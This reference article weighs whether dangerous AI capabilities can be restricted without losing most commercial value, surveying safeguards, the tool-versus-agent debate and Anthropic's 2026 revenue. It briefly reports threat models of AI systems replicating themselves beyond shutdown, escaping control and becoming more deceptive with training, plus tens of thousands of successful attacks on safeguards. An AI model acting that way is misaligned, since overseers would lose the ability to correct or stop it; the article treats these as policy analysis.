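# Can the most dangerous AI capabilities be restricted without losing most of AI's commercial value?

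## What would it mean to restrict a capability and keep most of the value?

Capability restriction is an approach to governing artificial intelligence (AI) that limits a few things AI systems can do, such as explaining how to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and leaves developers free to build and sell the rest. Supporters expect the industry to keep most of its commercial value. Critics answer that customers pay for breadth and the ability to work unsupervised, and that these same two properties make AI dangerous, so the danger can't be removed without losing the value. Which side is right may well depend on the capability and on what counts as value.

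### One model, many uses

The systems in dispute are mostly general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, whereas a chess program performs only one. To build such a model, a developer collects text and images from across the internet, then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Further training, partly on people's ratings of the model's answers, turns the model into something customers can use. The developer then adds other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters for harmful content. The American company OpenAI makes the model GPT-5 and sells ChatGPT, a system built around its models.

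Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the developer can then sell the same model for almost any purpose. A student can use it to revise for an exam, a programmer can use it to find a bug, and another company can rent it to run a customer-service chatbot under its own name. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that companies invest in general AI partly because they can try to make products for every sector at once instead of choosing one.

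Developers do not rely on one training run for long, though. More than 80 percent of the latest quarterly revenue of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Developers would therefore have to build any limit into each new model. This turnover also helps regulators, because at that pace a limit built into Anthropic's new models from today would cover most of its sales within about six months.

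Removing one capability from a general model is different from banning a product. When a government bans a pesticide, the factory can stop one production line and keep the others running, but a general model has no separate part for virology. Its abilities lie in billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve the model's answers, and no engineer wrote a weapons section that another engineer could delete. Dangerous and harmless abilities also often rest on the same learning, so a model that has read virology papers can help both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to cause harm. Dangerous requests can also look harmless. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give the example of a person who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car, and in another which wires have to touch to start it. Each answer alone is ordinary car repair, but together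 they explain how to start the car without a key.

### Four points at which a limit can act

Developers can restrict a capability by keeping the model from learning it, removing it after training, blocking it during use, or limiting who gets access.

The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as models that were protected only after training. Sorting the text is hard. Training sets hold a large part of the internet in many languages, filters make mistakes,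 and whether a passage is harmful often depends on who is reading it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also point out that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. That matters for some of the proposals below, because virology has its own literature that a developer can filter out, while the ability to carry out a long plan without supervision does not.

In unlearning, the developer alters a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or skills, which is cheaper than training it again from scratch. Both groups judge that unlearning can make models safer, but that some good uses of the lost knowledge or skills are lost too. The loss also tends not to last. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, even methods designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one round of adjustments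 to the model's weights.

Blocking in use puts limits in the system around the model and leaves the model unchanged. A safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers, can refuse a question about nerve agents. A sandbox can keep an AI system from posting to the internet or changing files, and a rule can require a person to approve each payment. These measures prevent a great deal of accidental harm, but they are weaker against determined attackers. In one competition, participants carried out over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. Screening also uses computing power, human approval takes time, and a sandbox is no use when the system's job requires it to act on the outside world.

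An access restriction limits who may use a capability that the system still has. Developers already choose among many degrees of access, from Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use, to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Intermediate options include staged releases to successively larger groups and trusted-access programmes, which Anthropic lists among its defences against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

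The stage at which a developer restricts a capability determines who loses it. Filtering the training data removes knowledge for both the vaccine researcher and the would-be poisoner, whereas restricting access lets the researcher keep it, provided somebody can tell the two apart. But once a developer publishes the weights, users can switch off external filters and nobody can recall the copies, so only limits inside the model itself can still be effective.

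### Which capabilities, and what people fear from them

Some of the proposals concern a model's knowledge of a particular subject. Others concern a system's autonomy or generality, whatever the subject. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts over many steps without human direction or approval. Generality is the range of tasks and subjects that one system can handle. Aguirre adds intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks, and considers systems most dangerous when all three are high.

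Some familiar systems lack one or two of the three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely competent in its one field but is neither general nor autonomous. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues add the hypothetical example of a car that drives better than any person. It would have autonomy and intelligence, but they see a negligible risk of losing control of it because it could only drive. Aguirre proposes building powerful systems that don't combine all three properties and that stay under human control, which he calls Tool AI.

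The capabilities that people have proposed to restrict, with the harm they fear from each, are these:

- Knowledge of biological and chemical weapons could carry a novice through steps that now require a trained specialist.
- Advanced hacking ability could let attackers find and exploit flaws in software faster than defenders repair them.
- Persuasion at scale could let a government or a fraudster shift the beliefs of millions of people, each through a conversation fitted to that person.
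- AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better ones, could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation builds a more capable successor before anyone has properly tested the last.
- Autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running, could leave nobody able to switch it off.
- Open-ended agency, meaning high autonomy in pursuit of goals with no fixed scope, could do irreversible damage before a person notices and, at the extreme, put a system beyond anyone's control.

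Several of these fears appear in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for a stock-market listing. The listed risks include weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement and growing autonomy, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence that it is likely. Better evidence comes from 2025, when several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

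### Three meanings of "value"

"Most of the value" can refer to at least three quantities, and they differ enormously in size.

The narrowest measure of AI's commercial value is the current revenue of AI companies. Anthropic, for example, took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

Projected gains in economic output are much larger and much less certain. Anthropic's prospectus puts the economic value of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion for 2025, and cites a forecast by the market-research firm International Data Corporation that AI will have a cumulative impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, as The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reported. The $40 trillion is about 1,200 times Anthropic's nine-month revenue, but it measures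 the value of work that AI might affect and is not a forecast of how much AI will add.

Estimating how much of such a projection depends on autonomy requires distinguishing automation from augmentation. In automation, AI does a task from start to finish in place of a person. In augmentation, AI helps a person who still does or directs the task. Neither implies a particular degree of autonomy. A translation program can automate the translation of a letter with almost no autonomy. A highly autonomous AI research assistant may work alone for hours and still only augment the lawyer who assigned the work. A limit on autonomy would therefore leave some automation unaffected and restrict some augmentation.

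The third quantity is benefit to society that no company captures. It includes the value of a good answer beyond what the user paid for it, and the value of a medical discovery to patients who never used the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe its scale by the number of users, at least 700 million a week for the leading systems, but do not put a monetary value on it. Revenue can be a poor guide to this benefit. Yeni Şafak reported that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, while Anthropic collected nearly two-thirds of the spending. A measure based on revenue would give that open-model traffic little weight, however useful it was to the people who generated it.

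The same restriction can therefore remove little value by one measure and a lot by another. If customers today mostly supervise their AI systems closely, a cap on autonomy would barely reduce present revenue, yet it could remove much of the revenue in any projection that assumes AI will replace workers outright. Aguirre thinks companies are really after that larger revenue, a significant fraction of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output. Filtering out virology could lose companies hardly any customers but prevent some vaccine research. A ban on publishing model weights might even raise revenue for companies that sell access to closed models, while harming researchers in poorer countries who could not afford to train their own.

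One company's revenue can also mislead. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. If a customer leaves for one of them, Anthropic's revenue falls, but there may be no loss to the economy.

### A simple accounting

The following formula is this reference's own device for keeping the parts of the argument separate:

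Retained value = (1 − f) × (1 − s(1 − r))

If all the legitimate value of AI, in whichever of the three senses, is set to 1, then s is the share that needs the restricted capability. Customers who lose the capability will turn to whatever the rules still permit, perhaps a slower supervised system or a specialised program, and these substitutes recover a fraction r of s. The direct loss is then s(1 − r). The remaining value suffers a further collateral loss, f, because the restriction also blocks, slows or raises the price of harmless uses. Under an access restriction, approved users lose nothing directly, so s covers only the users the rule shuts out.

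Two cases illustrate the calculation, using hypothetical numbers rather than estimates. In the first, a tenth of the value depends on the capability, substitutes recover half of that, and the collateral loss is 2 percent. The direct loss is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, so 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 percent of the value, remains. In the second, 60 percent of the value depends on the capability, substitutes recover only 30 percent of that, and the collateral loss is the same. The direct loss is 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.42, so 0.98 × 0.58, or about 57 percent, remains. That is more than half, but few investors would call it "most" of the value.

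The formula leaves out the harm that a restriction averts, so a restriction that retained only 57 percent of the value could still be worthwhile. It also treats s as fixed, which is a significant simplification in such a young market.

Collateral loss is not negligible. If f rises to 10 percent in the first case, retained value falls to about 86 percent, and the harmless uses account for more of the loss than the restricted capability does. But f is largely an engineering question, which developers can study by counting the harmless requests their safeguards refuse. The dispute is mostly about s and r, for which the evidence is harder to interpret. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to take Claude toward millions of autonomous collaborators that handle weeks-long assignments. If customers buy that, s for a limit on autonomy will rise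 well above anything current revenue shows. A defender of restriction can accept this and still argue that r is high. If s is 0.60 and substitutes recover 90 percent of it, retained value is back at about 92 percent.

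## Can tools deliver most of the value without autonomous general agents?

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, accounts or other systems. A tool, in the simplest sense, answers or recommends and leaves a person to act. If tools could do nearly everything customers want from agents, limiting autonomy would sacrifice little commercial value. People have debated whether they can since at least 2012, long before anyone sold either kind of system in its present form.

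### The 2012 argument over tool AI

The argument began when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding whether to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute assumed that such an AI would be an agent with a built-in goal, and it wanted to work out how to make that goal harmless. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that almost no existing software works like that. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

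Karnofsky thought that tools and agents differ in their last step. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then shows the user that action, with its likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. In most software a programmer can separate the calculating from the executing, so he thought a developer could simply leave the execution out. He argued that a very intelligent AI in "tool mode" could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe", and he expected people to build AI that way by default.

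Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that showing the user a plan is harder than it sounds. To explain a complicated plan, a program needs a model of the listener and some measure of what counts as a good explanation, and that measure can go wrong in much the same way as an agent's goal. He also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without a person's approval, because getting it each time would be more trouble than it was worth.

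Karnofsky had already considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that this called for security measures to stop them. That is a reasonable answer about safety, but he concedes that agents have some advantage worth racing for, and he leaves open how large it is.

### Agents as one product among many

The engineer Eric Drexler gave a different answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people value AI for the services it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every competence. The economy also needs a way to develop new services on demand, and developers can increasingly automate that work too. He called the eventual result comprehensive AI services. It would cover everything that people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that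 matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but no single system would have to hold all those abilities and pursue goals of its own. Agents would still exist as one class of product.

Cancer research was one of Drexler's examples. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, since the instruction doesn't rule these out. Drexler pointed out that medical research consists of many different jobs, from modelling cells to allocating money to treating patients, and that different systems could do them. Law and institutional rules already require people to oversee much of this work. He therefore counted oversight as part of the task, and on that view a system that removed it would not be a better product.

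Drexler also separated decisions by how fast someone has to make them. Computers can steer defensive missiles and trade at high frequency faster than people can, so anyone who insists on human control there will lose to someone who doesn't. Strategic decisions allow more time. A system that can make an excellent decision about a company's next five years can also offer several excellent options, and Drexler expected senior people to keep the choice for themselves.

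Drexler titled one section "AGI agents offer no compelling value", but he was writing about self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. He expected developers to sell agents with stable, bounded tasks, so a customer could still buy software that worked alone for a week on a defined job. His account is a good reason to doubt that anyone needs an unbounded agent, but it doesn't support a general cap on autonomy. It also relies heavily on automated AI research, which is one of the capabilities people want to restrict. Drexler conceded that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody would probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it.

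### What remains if one property is missing

Aguirre tries to draw a line where high autonomy, generality and intelligence meet. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep The Future Human*, grades the systems on the permitted side by risk. He considers systems with only one of the three properties the least problematic. Examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. Systems with two of the properties have wider uses but also higher risks, which would take major efforts to manage. He would allow a highly intelligent "oracle" that answers questions on any subject without acting, and general systems at human but not superhuman level. If a system has some autonomy, he wants a guarantee that its scope of action is limited, stated as a probability of failure with a reason to believe the number.

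This makes "tool" a much broader term than it was for Karnofsky. A robotic lawn mower acts without asking anyone, so it is a tool by Aguirre's definition but not by Karnofsky's. The more broadly a writer defines tools to include autonomous systems, the easier it is to claim that tools can do nearly everything. People on both sides of this dispute sometimes compare tools as one writer defines them with agents as another does.

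Aguirre claims that Tool AI can yield almost everything humanity wants from AI. He argues that we can do better nuclear physics by giving better instruments to the physicists we already have, without needing AI to be a nuclear physicist. He expects the AI industry to remain enormous under his limits. He also expects tools to displace a great deal of labour over a period of years, although they would replace fewer whole jobs than AGI would. On his account, then, much of the revenue from automation would survive. But he gives no figures for any of this, including the share of revenue that tools would earn. "Almost everything" is his judgement about which kinds of benefit tools can provide.

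Aguirre concedes that it would take longer to cure all diseases, which he calls "a real cost". At an illustrative discount rate of 3 percent a year, a cure that arrives ten years late keeps about 74 percent of its value, and one that arrives twenty years late keeps about 55 percent. For a patient who dies in the meantime, the loss is total. Aguirre replies that humanity can build the stronger systems later, once somebody can guarantee that they are safe, and that almost everyone will still benefit, whereas a catastrophe might leave no second chance. That is a strong argument for waiting if the danger is anywhere near as great as he believes, but it doesn't show that the loss from delay is small, and "almost everyone" is only true if the wait is fairly short. Aguirre also leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so he has an interest in making the sacrifice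 look modest.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and a second part answers questions by estimating how probable each answer is given those theories. A researcher might ask whether a compound will shrink a tumour and get back a probability with an explanation, but the system would take no action of its own. Its training would have one correct target, the true probability given the evidence, so the designers expect more computing power to bring it closer to that target and make it safer, whereas they think more training tends to make current systems more prone to deception.

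Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses for the system. It could help scientists, including with the design of experiments, help developers build more intelligent AI more safely, and act as a guardrail on agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. They say this path could deliver "many of the benefits" of AI, a weaker claim than Aguirre's. The guardrail is useful only if someone is running agents, and if it worked well, a good share of its commercial value might come from making them safe enough to sell.

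The Scientist AI proposal also acknowledges that a user could turn the system into an agent. The user would ask it what to do next to reach a goal, do it, report the result, and ask again. A short program could run that loop without the user. The same model could therefore be a tool in one company's product and an agent in another's, so a developer who wanted it to remain a tool would have to control what people connected to it.

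### What agents gain by acting

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they are better both at getting things done and at learning.

His argument about getting things done rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only some of its steps get faster. Suppose that a person's part takes a fraction h of the original time, and that AI makes everything else k times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by

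1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

which approaches 1/h as k grows. In Gwern's example, human oversight accounts for half the time that a trading system needs to reach a decision, so the system can never run more than twice as fast, however good the software becomes. A rival without the human would soon take its business.

The same formula gives a more encouraging result for tools used in slower work. If a lawyer needs three minutes to check a document that used to take an hour to write, h is 0.05 and the tool can make the lawyer at most twenty times as productive. An agent that needed no lawyer could exceed that limit, but a tool that made a lawyer even ten times as productive would be worth a great deal.

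Human checking can also make the result worse. Gwern describes the history of "advanced chess", in which each player has a computer to help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. If other work went the same way, customers would pay for human approval and get a worse product. But chess is unusually favourable to the machine because everybody agrees on what counts as winning. A patient who chooses between a longer life and a more comfortable one is partly deciding what the goal should be, and a better program doesn't make the patient's choice redundant.

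On learning, Gwern argues that an agent can go and get the experience it needs. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, reached positions that no human game had contained, and became better than any person. Gwern also gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. A recording of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that could only study the recording would have nothing to learn from, but one that could try, adjust and try again would make progress. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so Gwern concludes that, with enough training, the best agent should never be worse than the best tool.

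AlphaGo is one of Aguirre's examples of a controllable narrow system and one of Gwern's examples of why agents outcompete tools. Both descriptions are fair. The program learned by acting, but only inside a board game, and the finished product only plays Go. Gwern has good evidence that developers gain by letting systems act during training, but that doesn't mean customers have to receive a general agent.

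But it may be hard to keep training from producing an agent. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. If that is right, a highly capable general oracle might be difficult to make even for a company that sincerely wanted to sell one, so the most valuable product Aguirre would permit would also be the one companies could least count on having.

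Gwern expects customers to prefer agents unless they are much worse than tools, though he accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He makes a good case that agents are worth more and that tools would lose in an open market, but this doesn't imply that tools are worth little. He says that an agent benefits from being a better tool, since it has to understand its surroundings before it can act well in them.

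### A cleaner with a vacuum and a robot without one

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes a blunt commercial case for full automation in its essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). The essay compares two ways of improving how people clean rooms. An inventor could give a cleaner a vacuum, or a robotic arm that helps to pick up rubbish, but a person would still have to be in every room. Or the inventor could build a humanoid robot that cleans a room on its own, and a factory could then make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once, with no cleaners.

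If a hundred cleaners each do ten rooms a day, they clean 1,000 rooms in total. Equipment that triples their speed raises the total to 3,000, where it stays until someone hires more cleaners or improves the equipment again. Robots have greater potential because their owner can keep raising the total by buying more of them, but tripling every cleaner's output would still be a very large gain. Whether it would be most of the value depends on how many more rooms people would pay to have cleaned. For the economy as a whole, that is a question for growth models.

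The robot doesn't need to be general, either. Barnett and colleagues chose a humanoid, but a machine that could only clean rooms would remove the same bottleneck, and Aguirre could accept it as a tool. The example strongly supports autonomy in one job. Barnett and colleagues then extend it to virtually every job a person can do. Automating all of those jobs would require either thousands of specialised machines or a few general ones.

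Mechanize has an interest in the answer. Its essay calls full automation inevitable and desirable, and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

### Why generality pays

Generality is profitable for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. The simplest is that a developer can spread one training cost over many uses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a general model costs $500 million to train and $1 million to adapt to each use, while a specialised model for each use costs $20 million. Specialised models are much cheaper for a handful of uses, but the general model is cheaper from the 27th use onward. For a thousand uses, it costs $1.5 billion, compared with $20 billion for specialised models.

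A general model can also serve customers whom nobody would otherwise serve. At those prices, no company would build a specialised model for a task worth $5 million, but adapting the general one would be an easy decision. In a passage Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that making special software for every task in a modern economy would take so long that some tasks would change and new ones would appear before the work was finished.

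The other reason is that skills transfer between subjects. Drexler's example is machine translation. Systems trained on open-ended text form representations of meaning that aren't specific to any one language, and broad knowledge of the world can improve their translations. A system with some medical knowledge is likely to translate a hospital letter better than one with only vocabulary and grammar.

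Drexler did not think that sharing training costs and transferring skills between tasks required general products. A translation service can draw on broad knowledge and still only translate. A developer could therefore train one general model and sell many bounded services built on it, while keeping both benefits. Tool AI looks most commercially plausible here, because neither benefit depends on letting the model act unsupervised.

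The difficulty is work that spans several services. Someone organising a conference handles contracts, travel, budgets and a few hundred emails over several months. If each service handles only its own part, a person has to carry the work from one to the next, and every handover increases the human share of the time spent. Customers would pay to get rid of those handovers. Drexler's answer was that fully developed AI services would include one that coordinated the others behind a single seamless interface. But a system that can plan the conference, call on whatever services it needs and keep working for months is hard to distinguish from a general agent, although its parts may be easier for its makers to inspect and test. Aguirre also favours composite systems, provided people can monitor and strictly control them. How much more customers would pay for systems without such monitoring and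 control is perhaps the most important unknown in the dispute.

### Can tools survive the competition?

Even if tools could provide 80 percent of the value of agents, they might attract few customers, because buyers who can have the better product usually take it. Barnett and colleagues argue that whole societies behave the same way. They say a technology is easy to hold back when something else works about as well for nearly the same price, and that the United States could nearly end nuclear power because other fuels could generate the electricity. But nuclear weapons had no close substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

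Their other examples are failed restrictions. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years. They acknowledge that human cloning seems to be a counterexample, but think cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages will fail, although governments may be able to delay it or regulate its use.

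That last allowance is a large concession, because many proposals to limit autonomy would only delay or regulate it. The rule about substitutes can also support the case for restraint. Restraint is easy if tools are nearly as good as agents, because tools are then a close substitute, but it is expensive and hard to enforce if they are much worse. A high r, the fraction of lost value that substitutes recover in the earlier accounting, would make a restriction both cheaper and more likely to last. To show that tools are bound to lose, Barnett and colleagues must first show that tools are poor substitutes. Their support for this is the cleaning example, which is much more convincing for cleaning than for medicine or law.

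If a country bans the sale of a certain kind of agent, no domestic company can win customers by offering one. Aguirre proposes liability rules that would have a similar effect. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning they would pay even if nobody had been careless, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection. Agents would then cost more, so some customers would choose tools even without a ban. Foreign competition is harder to address. Bengio and colleagues agree with Mechanize that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits more safely.

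Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the Mechanize essay, argues that people have steered technology before. His main example is renewable energy, which was once too expensive to compete with coal and oil. Governments and investors supported it, and solar power in particular became cheaper as manufacturers produced more of it. Drago wants talented people and investors to do the same for AI that helps a person complete a task. He expects plenty of customers, because workers who fear automation will pay for whatever keeps them employable. He admits that he can't guarantee success, but says Mechanize can't either. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI aligned to individual users.

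Renewable energy shows that an uncompetitive technology can become competitive if enough people pay for it early on. But a solar farm and a coal plant sell the same electricity, while a company that buys an agent to avoid paying wages will not see a tool that needs an employee as the same product, even at a much lower price. Drago's argument also depends on timing. In 2025 he and Mechanize agreed that AI was more useful for helping workers than for replacing them, but this advantage shrinks as agents improve. He expects the market for helpful tools to become much less attractive if automation takes away ordinary people's incomes, so he wants the investment to happen before then.

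He hopes for powerful narrow systems like AlphaFold, but also for billions of personal models that would complete tasks and trade information on their users' behalf. These models would be agents, not tools in Karnofsky's sense. His objection to Mechanize is mostly about whom the agents would work for, and he seems to agree that people will want them.

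## What are customers paying for today?

Customers can now buy both of the products that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about in 2012. A company can pay for a chatbot that drafts a letter or an agent that works for hours repairing a program, so sales records should give some idea of how much the difference matters to buyers. Anthropic's records are the most useful because it sells both and had to disclose its accounts to investors before its stock-market listing. But the reported figures don't break down revenue by how much Claude does unsupervised, so any such breakdown has to be an estimate.

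### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, on October 26. The prospectus included accounts up to June, and Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment a week later. Press reports that give revenue by period include Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

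| Period | Revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Financial Express |
| 2024 | $386 million | Financial Express |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Financial Express |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Understanding AI |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Financial Express |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Financial Express |

Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, in February 2025. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) credits Claude Code with the surge at the start of 2026, and says Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for a way into a much bigger market beyond coding.

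Autonomy may not explain all of this growth, because Claude also became better at other things in the same period. Programmers were also paying for AI-written code before agents were common. By the end of May 2025, when Claude Code was three months old, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $3 billion a year, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. Most of that came from selling models to other companies, many of which used them in their own code-writing products.

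Growth slowed sharply over the summer. The Irish Times cites a calculation by the analyst Henry Blodget that Anthropic's revenue grew 88 percent in February 2026 but only 4 percent in September. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's models had temporarily fallen behind its rivals', in which case some customers may have bought their agents elsewhere.

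The October figures make saturation look less likely. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reported that Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose by $10 billion that month, or about 14 percent, to about $81 billion. But run rates are volatile. According to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions, so one busy month raises the whole projection.

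### Paying by the token

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging customers for the amount of text Claude reads and writes, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that customers paid about $3.8 billion this way in 2025 and $789 million for subscriptions, which makes the pay-per-use share about 83 percent. For the first half of 2026, *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) gives a share of 80 percent, and The Irish Times gives 83. The Irish Times figure matches the 2025 share, so it may be for that year, but either percentage of first-half revenue comes to roughly $13 billion.

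How customers are billed doesn't show how much autonomy they want from AI. A shop that has Claude label ten thousand customer reviews as positive or negative pays by the token, although each answer takes a single step. A programmer can run Claude Code, which is an agent, all day on a monthly subscription. Pay-per-use revenue therefore can't be treated as revenue from agents.

Agents use far more tokens per task. To fix a bug, an agent might read a dozen files, change two of them, run the tests, read the error message and try again, and the customer pays for the text at every step. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst explains that customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps, which raises tokens per task and therefore Anthropic's revenue. Grandhi likewise says Claude Code is driving spending as agents take on longer and more complex work.

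Revenue comes mostly from large customers. Nearly 12,000 customers that each spend more than $100,000 a year provided 74 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Grandhi. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months. Large customers often build Claude into their own products, which makes it harder to know what the final user did with it. Microsoft, for example, was reported in 2025 to be planning to put Claude into its Office programs. Its payments could then cover an agent rebuilding a spreadsheet or a person making an email more polite.

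### Heavy coders and everyone else

The best evidence that customers pay for agents is a comparison of spending among Anthropic's business customers. IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026) reports that, in the third quarter, customers who used Claude Code and ranked in the top 5 percent by spending paid about twenty times as much per month as ordinary business customers who didn't use it. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Both comparisons are probably per person, even though IT之家 refers to customers rather than users, because $75 a month would be very little for a whole company.

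Suppose a company has 1,000 Claude users, half of whom use Claude Code, and pays $75 a month for each of the other 500, or $37,500 in total. If the 5 percent refers to Claude Code users, the top group is 25 people. At twenty times $75, they cost $1,500 each, which also comes to $37,500. The 25 heaviest Claude Code users would therefore bring Anthropic as much money as all 500 people who don't use it.

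The remaining 475 coders presumably spend something too. If they cost only $75 each, coders account for about 66 percent of the company's bill. If only a quarter of the users are coders, the share falls to about 39 percent. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which proportion is closer, and companies that connect their own software to Claude may have a different pattern.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and growing, about 13 percent of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its first-quarter pace. This figure is best treated as a minimum for Anthropic's revenue from agents, because it leaves out agents that other companies build on Claude.

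Some people who don't code also use Claude for more than chat. In January 2026 Anthropic released an early version of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files, moves between programs and carries out multi-step tasks. Rijo reports that people adopted it faster than Claude Code at the same stage. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application, so a user can now ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. This will make it even harder to separate chat revenue from agent revenue.

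### The business of answering questions

OpenAI's early revenue is good evidence that AI assistance can sell without much autonomy. The company took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and told Bloomberg late that year that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, as Silicon UK reported. Before Claude Code existed, then, a chatbot that mostly answered users' requests was earning at least about $1.85 billion a year, several times Anthropic's total revenue for 2024.

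People also used the two companies' products differently. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of Claude use in September 2025 but less than 8 percent of ChatGPT use, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025). In 18 percent of ChatGPT queries, users were looking for specific information, as they would with a search engine. Anthropic's revenue therefore probably overstates how much the whole industry depends on coding agents.

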